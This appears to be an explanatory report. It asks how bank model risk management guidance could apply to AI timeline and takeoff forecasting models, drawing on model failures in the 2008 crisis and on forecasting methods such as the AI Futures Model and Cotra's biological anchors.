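# Applying bank model risk management to quantitative AI timeline and takeoff models

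## Bank model risk management and AI forecasting models

Model risk management is the practice of examining and controlling the quantitative models behind an organisation's decisions. It developed in banking, where banks use models to price loans, value securities and help set the capital they hold against losses. A bank following the practice keeps an inventory of its models, asks people who did not build a model to test its assumptions and code, compares the model's estimates with later events, and limits what staff may use it for. US bank regulators published detailed guidance on the practice in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026.

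Researchers who study advanced AI also rely on quantitative models. Timeline models estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, and takeoff models estimate how fast it will improve from there. Both extend trends in computing power and in the measured abilities of AI systems beyond the available data. People cite the results when they argue over whether to slow AI development, yet no regulator requires anyone to check these models the way a bank checks a credit model. How well banks' practices suit these models is an open question. That question is separate from how banks should control the AI they use themselves, such as chatbots and fraud detectors.

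### Models and model risk

The current US guidance is SR 26-2, a supervisory letter issued on 17 April 2026 by the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex calculation method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic of the kind done in spreadsheets, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them.

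The same text defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions that rest on a model's output. The earlier version, the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defined it more broadly, to include any adverse consequence of relying on incorrect or misused output, such as poor strategy or a damaged reputation. The broader definition suits AI forecasting better because, if a forecast of advanced AI is wrong by fifteen years, most of the damage will be to laws, research priorities and safety preparations, and little of it will be financial.

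The 2011 text gives two causes of model risk. A model may be wrong because its theory is mistaken, its data are poor, its code has a bug, or a simplification made to keep the calculation manageable has distorted the result. Or a user may misapply a sound model. Banks do this on purpose when they use an existing model for a new product, and by accident when the market or their customers change and the model does not. Developers can repair a wrong model, but when a sound model doesn't suit the task, the bank has to restrict its use or build another.

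In 2011 the regulators also said that a calculation counts as a model even if every input comes from expert judgement, so long as the output is a number. The 2026 text drops that statement but still treats the developer's judgement as a source of risk. It recommends testing that judgement against outcomes when a design relies on it heavily, and AI forecasting models rely on it very heavily.

### How much a model matters

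Under SR 26-2, how closely a bank examines a model depends on four properties. A small hypothetical example shows how they combine.

Suppose a bank builds a model that uses unemployment and house prices to predict what share of its home loans will default next year. The model's *inherent risk* comes from its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. This model has two inputs and one large assumption, that borrowers will behave as they did over the past fifteen years. The bank first uses it to decide how many people should staff the phone line for customers who are behind on payments. *Exposure* is how much weight the output has in the bank's decisions, and here it amounts to a few weeks of overtime. The model's *purpose* is also minor. Exposure and purpose together determine *materiality*, so the bank can reasonably call this model immaterial, record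 it in a list, and watch for changes in how staff use it.

A year later, the finance department starts using the same model to set capital for a $10 billion loan book. The code hasn't changed, so the inherent risk hasn't either. But exposure has grown from some overtime to $10 billion, and regulators rank managing financial risk among the more serious purposes. The model is now highly material and needs a thorough examination. If the developers had also added thirty inputs and guessed half of the coefficients, the inherent risk would have risen too, increasing the overall risk. SR 26-2 contains no formula for these judgments. A bank assesses the inherent risk and interprets it in light of the model's materiality.

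A bank can also misuse the model when its mathematics is correct. If another team uses it for loans to landlords, whose ability to pay depends on rents and vacancies, its output may be badly wrong for them even though it remains accurate for the families whose loan data was used to build it.

The regulators also ask banks to consider model risk in aggregate. Models that share an assumption or a data source can all fail at once, and a bank that has checked each one separately may not anticipate this.

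### Validation

Validation is the examination of whether a model performs as expected, how reliable it is and where its limits lie. SR 26-2 divides it into three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness*: reviewers assess whether the design, the assumptions, the qualitative judgements and the choice of data stand up to criticism.
- *Outcomes analysis*: they compare the model's outputs with what happened in the world, for instance by backtesting, which sets past forecasts against the later record.
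- *Ongoing monitoring*: they keep checking, as products, customers, data and markets change, that the model still performs as it should.

Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, a bank may use the model before validation, provided it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and puts controls on its use. The regulators acknowledge that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. All of this depends on "effective challenge", their term for critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

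### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

US guidance on the subject predates both letters. The OCC wrote about credit-scoring models in 1997 and about model validation in May 2000. On 4 April 2011, after a financial crisis in which several models that banks trusted had failed, the OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued the lasting standard, which most people in banking know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It extended the earlier advice from validation to the whole life of a model, including its development, its use and the duties of a bank's board. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), addressed it to every banking organisation that the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for size and complexity. The FDIC adopted the text in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the guidance.

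SR 26-2 keeps most of the ideas in the 2011 guidance but loosens its demands. The definition of a model now includes the word "complex" and excludes spreadsheet arithmetic. The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also apply to a smaller bank with many complicated models. The 2011 text had no size threshold, and the FDIC had set its own at $1 billion. A law firm's comparison, Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), lists other provisions that the regulators dropped: the review of each model at least once a year, the board's annual review of model policy, and the advice to tie validators' pay to the quality of their criticism. The firm also credits the new text with a proper framework for judging materiality, a term the 2011 text used without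 explaining how to apply it.

The largest change concerns enforcement. SR 11-7 was never formally binding, but it referred to "supervisory expectations" and did not say it was unenforceable, so banks could not be sure how examiners would treat a departure from it. SR 26-2 explicitly states that it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies this by stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Examiners can still act against a bank whose poor control of models leads it into unsafe practices or a breach of law.

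A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", but older kinds of machine learning remain in scope. The OCC began to fill that gap in November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", now the official US term for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence (OCC, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. The name may confuse readers because AI forecasters use "superintelligence" to mean an AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, which does not exist yet, while the OCC's framework is about lending, payments and customer service.

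The withdrawn 2011 text is often the more useful of the two for someone who wants to borrow the practices but has no duty to comply with them. It explains in detail how to test a model at extreme inputs, why users seldom challenge a result that favours them, and how to report a range of estimates to avoid false precision.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

British and Canadian regulators have not followed the American loosening. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks, and its *SS1/23* (2023) has applied since 17 May 2024 and is still in force. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. It covers a narrower set of firms than the US text, only those with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, but a broader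 range of models, since it applies regardless of technology. The PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) extended its scope by requiring these firms to judge their stress-testing models by it as well. In *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, written for the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, Lagan interprets that amendment as closing a gap that had been open since 2023.

Canada has gone furthest. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published *Guideline E-23* (2025) on 11 September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to every federally regulated financial institution, including insurers, whereas the 2017 guideline covered deposit-taking institutions. OSFI defines a model as any application of theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions, or of statistical techniques, that processes data to produce results, and it explicitly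 includes AI and machine learning. Every model gets a risk rating, which determines how often and how deeply reviewers examine it.

### What AI timeline and takeoff models produce

A timeline model gives a probability distribution over the date of an AI milestone. A takeoff model describes how fast AI progresses from one advanced milestone to the next. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published the *AI Futures Model* (AIFM), which combines the two. The AIFM simulates how AI comes to automate and accelerate the software side of AI research. It repeats the simulation many times with different parameter settings and records when each run passes each milestone.

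Two milestones recur throughout this literature. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as an AI for which the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding. The milestone for research as a whole is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The two differ mostly in research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

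These definitions are somewhat loose. The December 2025 post describes an AC as able to replace a project's entire coding staff. That is a stricter test than whether a company would choose AI over its engineers if forced to pick one, because the company might choose AI while the engineers were still doing useful work. No company is likely to actually face that choice. Deciding whether the milestone has been reached will therefore take judgement, whereas a bank can readily tell whether a loan has defaulted.

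Beyond SAR, the AI Futures Project tracks two more milestones. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or outperforms the leading human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, counts the time to AC or SAR as timelines and the time from SAR to ASI as takeoff. Other takeoff figures start at AC, so two takeoff figures may not be comparable.

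In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the AIFM's builders, gave a timelines forecast with a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085. He had started from the model's median of late 2030 and used his judgement to move it later. On takeoff, the model with his parameters gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year. These forecasts change quickly. In April 2026 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November Lifland and colleagues all thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially.

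In banks' terms, the AIFM is a model with high inherent risk. The AI Futures Project warns that only some of the parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. METR found that changing a single parameter, which governs whether AI's progress on longer coding tasks speeds up, could shift the date of AC from 2028 to 2049. Materiality is harder to measure without a loan portfolio, but it is surely not low, because the model's builders conclude from a 2027 forecast that pausing or pacing frontier development is "incredibly urgent".

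The American guidance, SR 26-2, excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and it would do harm if AI forecasters copied that exclusion. The same December 2025 post includes a much simpler forecast that would be excluded. It starts with AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, and calculates that revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if that growth continued. Readers may find this as persuasive as the full simulation, yet all the risk comes from the assumption that the growth continues.

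AI forecasters can use bank guidance as a standard of comparison, because it sets out in detail what careful users require of a model before they act on it. The guidance does not bind AI forecasters, no supervisor examines them, and the US guidance has never formally bound banks either. The two settings differ most in who controls how a model is used. A bank can forbid its staff to apply a model outside its purpose, while the AIFM is on a public website where anyone can change the parameters and quote the result. Nobody has the authority to stop someone from misusing the forecast by repeating Lifland's median of 2032 without the 90th percentile of 2085.

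## How bank models failed before and during the 2008 crisis

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 began in the American mortgage market. Annual subprime lending, or mortgage lending to borrowers with weak credit, grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. When house prices fell, many of these borrowers defaulted, and banks lost heavily on securities that rating agencies had judged almost free of risk. The agencies' rating models failed badly, as did the models banks used to measure their trading risk and a federal regulator's test of the country's two largest mortgage companies.

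### Ratings of collateralised debt obligations

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a set of claims on the payments from a pool of loans or bonds. The issuer sells these claims in slices called tranches, ranked by the order in which they take losses. Junior investors lose money as soon as assets in the pool start to default, while senior investors lose nothing until defaults have wiped out every tranche below theirs. A senior tranche can therefore be safer than any of the assets behind it.

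Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the idea with a pool of two $1 loans. Each has a 10% chance of default and pays nothing if it defaults. The issuer sells a junior and a senior tranche of $1 each. The junior tranche fails if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the junior tranche with probability 19%. But suppose both borrowers work at the same factory, and only its closure would make either of them default. The loans then always default together, so the senior tranche fails 10% of the time, ten times as often as before, even though neither loan has become riskier.

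To estimate how often defaults would coincide, the agencies used a Gaussian copula, a formula that joins separate default probabilities into one joint distribution. In its simplest form, each loan *i* gets a hidden score:

X_i = √ρ · M + √(1 − ρ) · Z_i

M is a random number shared by all the loans and represents the state of the economy. Z_i is a separate random number for each loan. Both come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A loan defaults if its score falls below a threshold. For a loan with a 10% chance of default, the threshold is −1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below that value 10% of the time. The correlation, ρ, determines how much of each score comes from the economy. An analyst draws the numbers many thousands of times, passes the losses from each run through the tranches, and counts how often each tranche loses money. For the two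 loans above, the senior tranche has a 2.2% chance of failure with a correlation of 0.3 and a 5.6% chance with a correlation of 0.8.

Most of the CDOs at the centre of the crisis contained tranches of mortgage-backed securities, which issuers had already cut from pools of mortgages, rather than loans themselves. Many of these tranches were rated BBB, near the bottom of the "investment grade" range, which runs from AAA down to BBB−. To rate such a CDO, an agency needed a default probability for each security, an estimate of how much investors would recover after a default, and a correlation between the securities.

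In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, the sociologist MacKenzie (2011) used interviews and documents to reconstruct how the agencies chose the correlation. Standard & Poor's (S&P) released its rating software, CDO Evaluator, in November 2001 with a correlation of 0.3 between securities from the same sector, such as subprime mortgages. According to one interviewee, S&P had too few defaults on record to estimate the correlation reliably, so it used the 0.3 it already assumed for companies in the same industry. Moody's settled on a similar value. With these inputs, an issuer could buy BBB tranches, pool them, and get an AAA rating for most of the resulting CDO. Another interviewee thought that a correlation of 0.5 would have made such CDOs unprofitable to issue.

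The default probabilities were also far too low. MacKenzie compares the three-year probabilities in S&P's software in June 2006 with the share of subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007 that had defaulted by July 2009:

| Rating of the mortgage security | Assumed default probability | Share in default by July 2009 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12.5 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
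| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

The periods don't match exactly, since some of these securities were four years old by July 2009 and others only two, but that cannot explain errors this large. The table covers the mortgage securities inside the CDOs. The AAA mortgage securities had mostly avoided default, but AAA tranches of CDOs built from the lower-rated ones suffered heavy losses. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) identified 727 publicly traded CDOs of this kind, worth $641 billion at issue, and estimated total write-downs of $420 billion. Even the senior AAA tranches lost 55% of their value on average.

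Coval and colleagues used a simulation to show how small an error could do this. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, gave each bond a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and set the correlation at 0.20 within each pool and zero between pools. They divided each pool into a junior tranche that absorbed losses up to 6%, a middle tranche that absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and a senior tranche. The middle tranche received a BBB− rating and the senior tranche AAA. They then pooled the 40 middle tranches and divided the new pool at the same points, much as issuers did with mortgage securities. The middle tranche of this second-layer CDO received a AAA rating.

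When they then raised the bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5%, the second-layer middle tranche fell from AAA to the BBB range, even though the bonds themselves stayed in the BB range. At 10%, it lost half of its expected payoff and no longer qualified for any rating. Doubling the correlation to 0.40 took it from AAA to the B range, well into junk. The senior tranche of an ordinary one-layer CDO lost only 0.01% of its expected payoff at a default probability of 10%. The copula was therefore tolerable for one layer of tranches but dangerous for two, because the second layer magnified every error in the first. The simulation also understated the second layer's risk, because it assumed that bonds in different pools defaulted independently, while subprime pools contained similar loans made in the same years and often in the same places.

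An agency could have run this sensitivity test on its own software. A challenger model, meaning a different method of estimating the same quantity, would also have exposed the problem, and MacKenzie found that one agency briefly had one. Around 2006, some of its CDO specialists, out of curiosity, simulated the mortgages underneath the BBB tranches instead of starting from the tranches' ratings. They found a correlation between tranches of about 0.8. It was this high because issuers had already spread each mortgage pool across many borrowers and regions, which removed most of the local risk. The remaining risk was mainly that house prices would fall nationally, and pooling the tranches again did little to reduce it. The specialists never wrote up the result; they thought their method was simplistic, and another group was responsible for these CDOs.

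### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should have only a small, specified chance of exceeding over a given period. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99% confidence is $100 million, the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR doesn't measure how large the losses on those days will be, so a bank that loses $5 billion on its one bad day in a hundred can have the same VaR as a bank that loses $101 million. Banks use VaR to limit how much risk their traders take, and regulators have let them use it to calculate how much capital they must hold.

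Analysts often estimate VaR by historical simulation. They recalculate the value of today's portfolio using the market movements of each of, say, the past 500 trading days. The fifth-largest loss is then roughly the 99% VaR.

Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of AAA CDO tranches whose price never moved more than 0.05% in a day during those 500 days. The method cannot produce a VaR above $5 million, whatever the true risk. If the price then falls 2% in a day, the bank loses $200 million, at least forty times its VaR. The estimate will hardly change the next morning, because one such loss among 500 days barely affects the fifth-largest loss. The VaR would reflect the new conditions only after several such days.

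The real data before 2007 had the same defect. Coval and colleagues note that the market for these securities grew during a period of fairly strong economic growth and few defaults. There were also few prices, because investors usually bought CDO tranches and kept them, MacKenzie writes. Traders had no public index of subprime mortgage securities until the ABX began in January 2006, so at the start of 2007 an analyst had about a year of daily ABX prices, nearly all from a calm market. One ABX index, which tracked BBB-rated securities, fell from a high of 98.35 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

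In 2007 and 2008, UBS, the largest Swiss bank, lost more than its VaR on far more days than the two or three a year that a 99% measure allows. MacKenzie cites figures that put its write-downs on CDOs of mortgage securities at $21.9 billion. Cordell and colleagues name UBS as one of four dealers whose CDOs performed worst. These dealers also took large write-downs themselves, often because they had kept the most senior tranches of CDOs they had created. Those tranches typically paid only about a quarter of a percentage point more than the benchmark interest rate, so a bank would want billions of dollars of them only if it believed they carried almost no risk.

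Backtesting would have given little warning here, because a VaR calculated from calm days will keep passing while the calm lasts. A reviewer needed to ask which conditions were missing from the 500 days, and then revalue the portfolio under a national fall in house prices. A VaR model can also fail because of mistakes in its construction, as JPMorgan's did in 2012, but the calculation in this example could be entirely correct.

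### The stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies founded by the US government, buy mortgages from lenders and either hold them or guarantee them for investors. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgage debt. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to develop a stress test, which would estimate whether each company could survive ten years of specified bad conditions.

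OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test, which came into force in 2002. Three prominent economists concluded that if the companies could meet the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero". Both companies comfortably met the standard in all 24 quarters it was in force. On 6 September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

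In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its default model on loans made between 1979 and 1997, and never re-estimated the parameters. The inputs included the age of each loan, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and the probability that the borrower owed more than the house was worth. During the crisis, defaults were four to five times what the model predicted.

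Frame and colleagues gave OFHEO's model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so a bad forecast of house prices could not explain its errors. The model still predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default over two years. The actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. The link between house prices and defaults had changed. In data from before 2000, borrowers who had borrowed more than 90% of the house's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to the end of 2008, they were sixteen times as likely.

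The economists then kept the same equations but re-estimated the model every quarter on the latest seven years of data, which alone cut the forecast errors after 2006 by about half. They also tried adding variables that had become common in mortgage models. House prices for smaller areas and unemployment helped most, while credit scores and loan documentation had no significant effect on the forecasts.

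These changes would have affected how much capital the test required. The law set minimum capital at 0.45% of the mortgages guaranteed. With OFHEO's original parameters, estimated losses under stress did not exceed that minimum until the third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed, but with re-estimated parameters they exceeded it in the fourth quarter of 2007. When the government took over the companies, estimated losses were 0.51% of the loans under the original model, 1.7% under the re-estimated model, and 3.7% under the model with extra variables.

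The house-price scenario was a second weakness. OFHEO assumed a fall of 11% from peak to trough, but prices fell by almost 18%. The law required it to base the scenario on the worst regional mortgage losses on record, so it used the path of prices in the south-central states in the 1980s. Frame and colleagues accept that a scenario can turn out too mild without the test being badly designed, because requiring companies to survive every conceivable fall would impose large costs. They are more critical of the scenario's timing, because it had house prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans are at increasing risk of default. If OFHEO had used the real path of prices after 2006 together with the improved model, the estimated losses would have been above the minimum in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the companies failed.

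Even this improved test covered only the loans already on the companies' books, because OFHEO assumed that they would do no new business. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them, however good its parameters were. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, had advised against modelling new business in 2002 because the assumptions would be "inherently speculative". The objection was reasonable, but leaving out new loans amounted to assuming that they did not matter.

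### Why validation guidance did not prevent the failures

The OCC, a US bank regulator, had already advised banks on these problems in its May 2000 guidance on model validation, Bulletin 2000-16. It recommended that banks document each model, have people independent of its developers review it, and check its inputs, its calculations and the reports that managers received. It also recommended comparing a model's results with those of other models and with actual outcomes. Following this advice would have exposed many of the problems in the three cases above.

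The OCC supervised national banks and had no authority over the rating agencies or the trading business of an investment bank such as Merrill Lynch. OFHEO was a separate regulator with its own statute. The OCC's limited jurisdiction only partly explains the model failures, since Citigroup, whose main subsidiary was a national bank, wrote down $34.1 billion on CDOs of mortgage securities.

An AAA rating on a tranche was the output of someone else's model, but a bank that bought the tranche could treat the rating as a fact about the security. The international capital rules of the time encouraged this by requiring banks to hold only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade ones. According to Coval and colleagues, regulators tied capital to ratings and investors left their checking to the agencies, but neither group asked whether AAA meant the same thing for a CDO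 as for a corporate bond.

The law required OFHEO to publish the stress test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Any material change then required a cumbersome public rule-making process. The companies also had formidable political influence. They spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. Frame and colleagues think this made OFHEO's staff reluctant to change anything that might hurt the companies. This is an interpretation of the agency's motives, but it is consistent with OFHEO's failure to make a simple update. Publishing the model let outsiders examine it, but it also let the companies see which risks the model did not capture and take those risks.

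People still dispute how much of the failure was honest error and how much was self-interest, especially for the ratings. Self-interest is easy to argue because issuers paid for the ratings and could choose among agencies, and Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating structured products such as CDOs. Coval and colleagues cite an internal exchange, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission uncovered, in which a rating analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

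MacKenzie gives several reasons to doubt that greed was the main cause. The 0.3 correlation looked cautious when S&P chose it in 2001. Subprime securities then typically made up only 30–40% of the assets in these CDOs, and a purely statistical estimate from mortgage-pool losses between 1995 and 2002 would have given just 0.06. The agencies also analysed CDOs of corporate CDOs down to the underlying company debts, even though this made those products less profitable for the issuers who paid the agencies. They did not do this for CDOs of mortgage securities, where the work crossed the boundary between two departments. Some of the biggest losers also had no fees at stake. For example, a trading group at Morgan Stanley lost $9 billion after taking on the risk of senior CDO tranches that other banks had created.

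Misuse probably explains more than either side of this argument allows. By 2004, subprime securities commonly made up three-quarters or more of a CDO's assets, but the rating agencies were still using a correlation chosen for more varied pools. The original error was understandable. Incentives mattered more later, when nobody with the power to change the figure had much reason to look for a higher one. Independent reviewers inside the agencies could have found the problem, but they would have needed enough authority to stop a very profitable line of business.

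### The weaknesses exposed

All three models relied on short or calm samples. Large-scale subprime lending was only about a decade old, so the data included no national fall in house prices while so many borrowers were weak. More observations from the same good years would have made the estimates look more precise without making them more relevant. Coval and colleagues recommend treating the parameters themselves as uncertain, which would have left far fewer securities with an AAA rating. AI timeline models have a short record of a different kind, because the trends they extend have not yet reached the milestones the models forecast.

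Risk checks that looked independent relied on shared assumptions. Investors in CDOs typically wanted ratings from at least two agencies, and S&P and Moody's each rated between 85% and 95% of all CDOs. Since both used a correlation of about 0.3, the second rating gave little protection against an error in the first. Cordell and colleagues found no significant difference in losses between AAA tranches rated by those two agencies and tranches that Fitch had also rated. The CDOs' assets also overlapped, because issuers placed 5,496 BBB-rated subprime securities in these CDOs 36,901 times, either directly or through contracts that tracked them. An investor who bought several CDOs to spread the risk could end up exposed to the same bad mortgages several times over.

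Stale parameters are the easiest of these weaknesses to fix, but in the OFHEO case even the re-estimated model lagged behind the rise in defaults, because a seven-year window contains mostly old data. Acting on an earlier warning would also have been painful. OFHEO might have had to make the companies raise capital, charge more or lend less, and Frame and colleagues point out that the resulting shortage of mortgage credit could have made the crisis worse.

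Finally, people ignored limits that others had already identified. In 2005 analysts at Lehman Brothers warned that new BBB subprime securities risked a downgrade if annual house price growth merely slowed to 5%. In March 2007 an employee of First Pacific Advisors, an investment firm, asked staff at Fitch what their mortgage model assumed. Coval and colleagues reprint an account of the conversation by the firm's chief executive. Fitch's staff said they assumed that house prices would keep rising by a low or middle single-digit percentage a year, as they had for fifty years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year, with damage that might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

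## How AI timeline and takeoff models turn compute into dates

AI timeline models turn assumptions about computing power into a date, and takeoff models turn them into a length of time, much as the rating agencies' models turned assumptions about defaults into a letter grade. The best-known timeline and takeoff models range from a spreadsheet to a simulation of the whole economy, but share most of their steps.

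### From spending to a date

Developers train an AI system by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The number a developer can afford depends on the budget and on how many operations a dollar buys. Better algorithms then reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters combine all three into effective compute:

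effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The models measure algorithmic efficiency against a base year. A developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms.

To get a date, the forecaster also needs a mapping from effective compute to what an AI can do, and a threshold, the level of ability that counts as the milestone.

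This example uses invented round numbers. The largest training run costs $1 billion and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run uses 10²⁷ FLOP. Each year, spending doubles, FLOP per dollar rises by a quarter and algorithmic efficiency quadruples, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 1.25 × 4 = 10. Today's AI can complete coding tasks that take a person one hour, and each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies that length by ten. The forecaster judges that an AI able to complete 1,000-hour tasks, about six months of full-time work, could take over all of a company's coding. Going from one hour to 1,000 hours takes three tenfold increases in effective compute, so the milestone is three years away.

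If spending stopped growing now, effective compute would grow only fivefold a year and the wait would be 4.3 years. If the threshold were 10,000 hours, the wait would be four years at the original growth rate. A forecaster who is unsure of the inputs can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times with randomly drawn values. The resulting dates form the model's probability distribution.

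AI helps with AI research and earns money that developers spend on more chips. The example leaves out this feedback by treating growth as independent of AI. Takeoff models have to include at least some of it, because it determines how fast progress goes once AI can do most of the work.

### Cotra's biological anchors

The oldest way to set the threshold is to compare computers with the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's operations per second to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000, and each arrived at the late 2020s, according to the AI Futures Project. A computer as fast as a brain still has to learn, so in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation the learning would take. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy,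 a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. It forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first estimated the FLOP needed to train transformative AI using 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained one, so she used six comparable quantities from biology, which she called anchors.

Two of the anchors count computation directly. For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised the figure about a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, partly because AI systems already needed far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons.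 She assumed that the average ancestor performed about as much computation as a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The other four anchors start from an AI that does about as much computation as a brain, and estimate how much training it would need:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the AI performs per "subjective second", the time the AI takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. P is the number of parameters, the values that a neural network learns. K × P^α is the number of data points the network must learn from, with K and α estimated from experiments on existing networks. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many subjective seconds must pass before a developer can tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This may be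 one second for an AI that predicts the next word in a sentence, or months for an AI that learns to run research projects.

Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, and α at about 0.8. To see how much depends on H, suppose training takes a round 10 trillion data points. The requirement is then 10¹⁶ × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP with a horizon of one second, and 10³⁵ FLOP with a horizon of a million seconds, or about 12 days. Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty, so she divided the neural network anchor into three by horizon length. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon but sets P equal to the number of bytes in the human genome.

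The weights in the table are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor is the right one. The typical requirements come from a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends. For comparison, Google trained PaLM, a leading language model of 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
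| Short-horizon network | Horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

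Cotra treated the long-horizon network as the "naive" default. This default assumes that a transformative AI must learn new skills over months, as people do, and that developers will find no shortcut for teaching it. She put the most weight on the medium horizon because she expected some shortcuts to work, such as breaking long tasks into short ones or having people rate intermediate steps.

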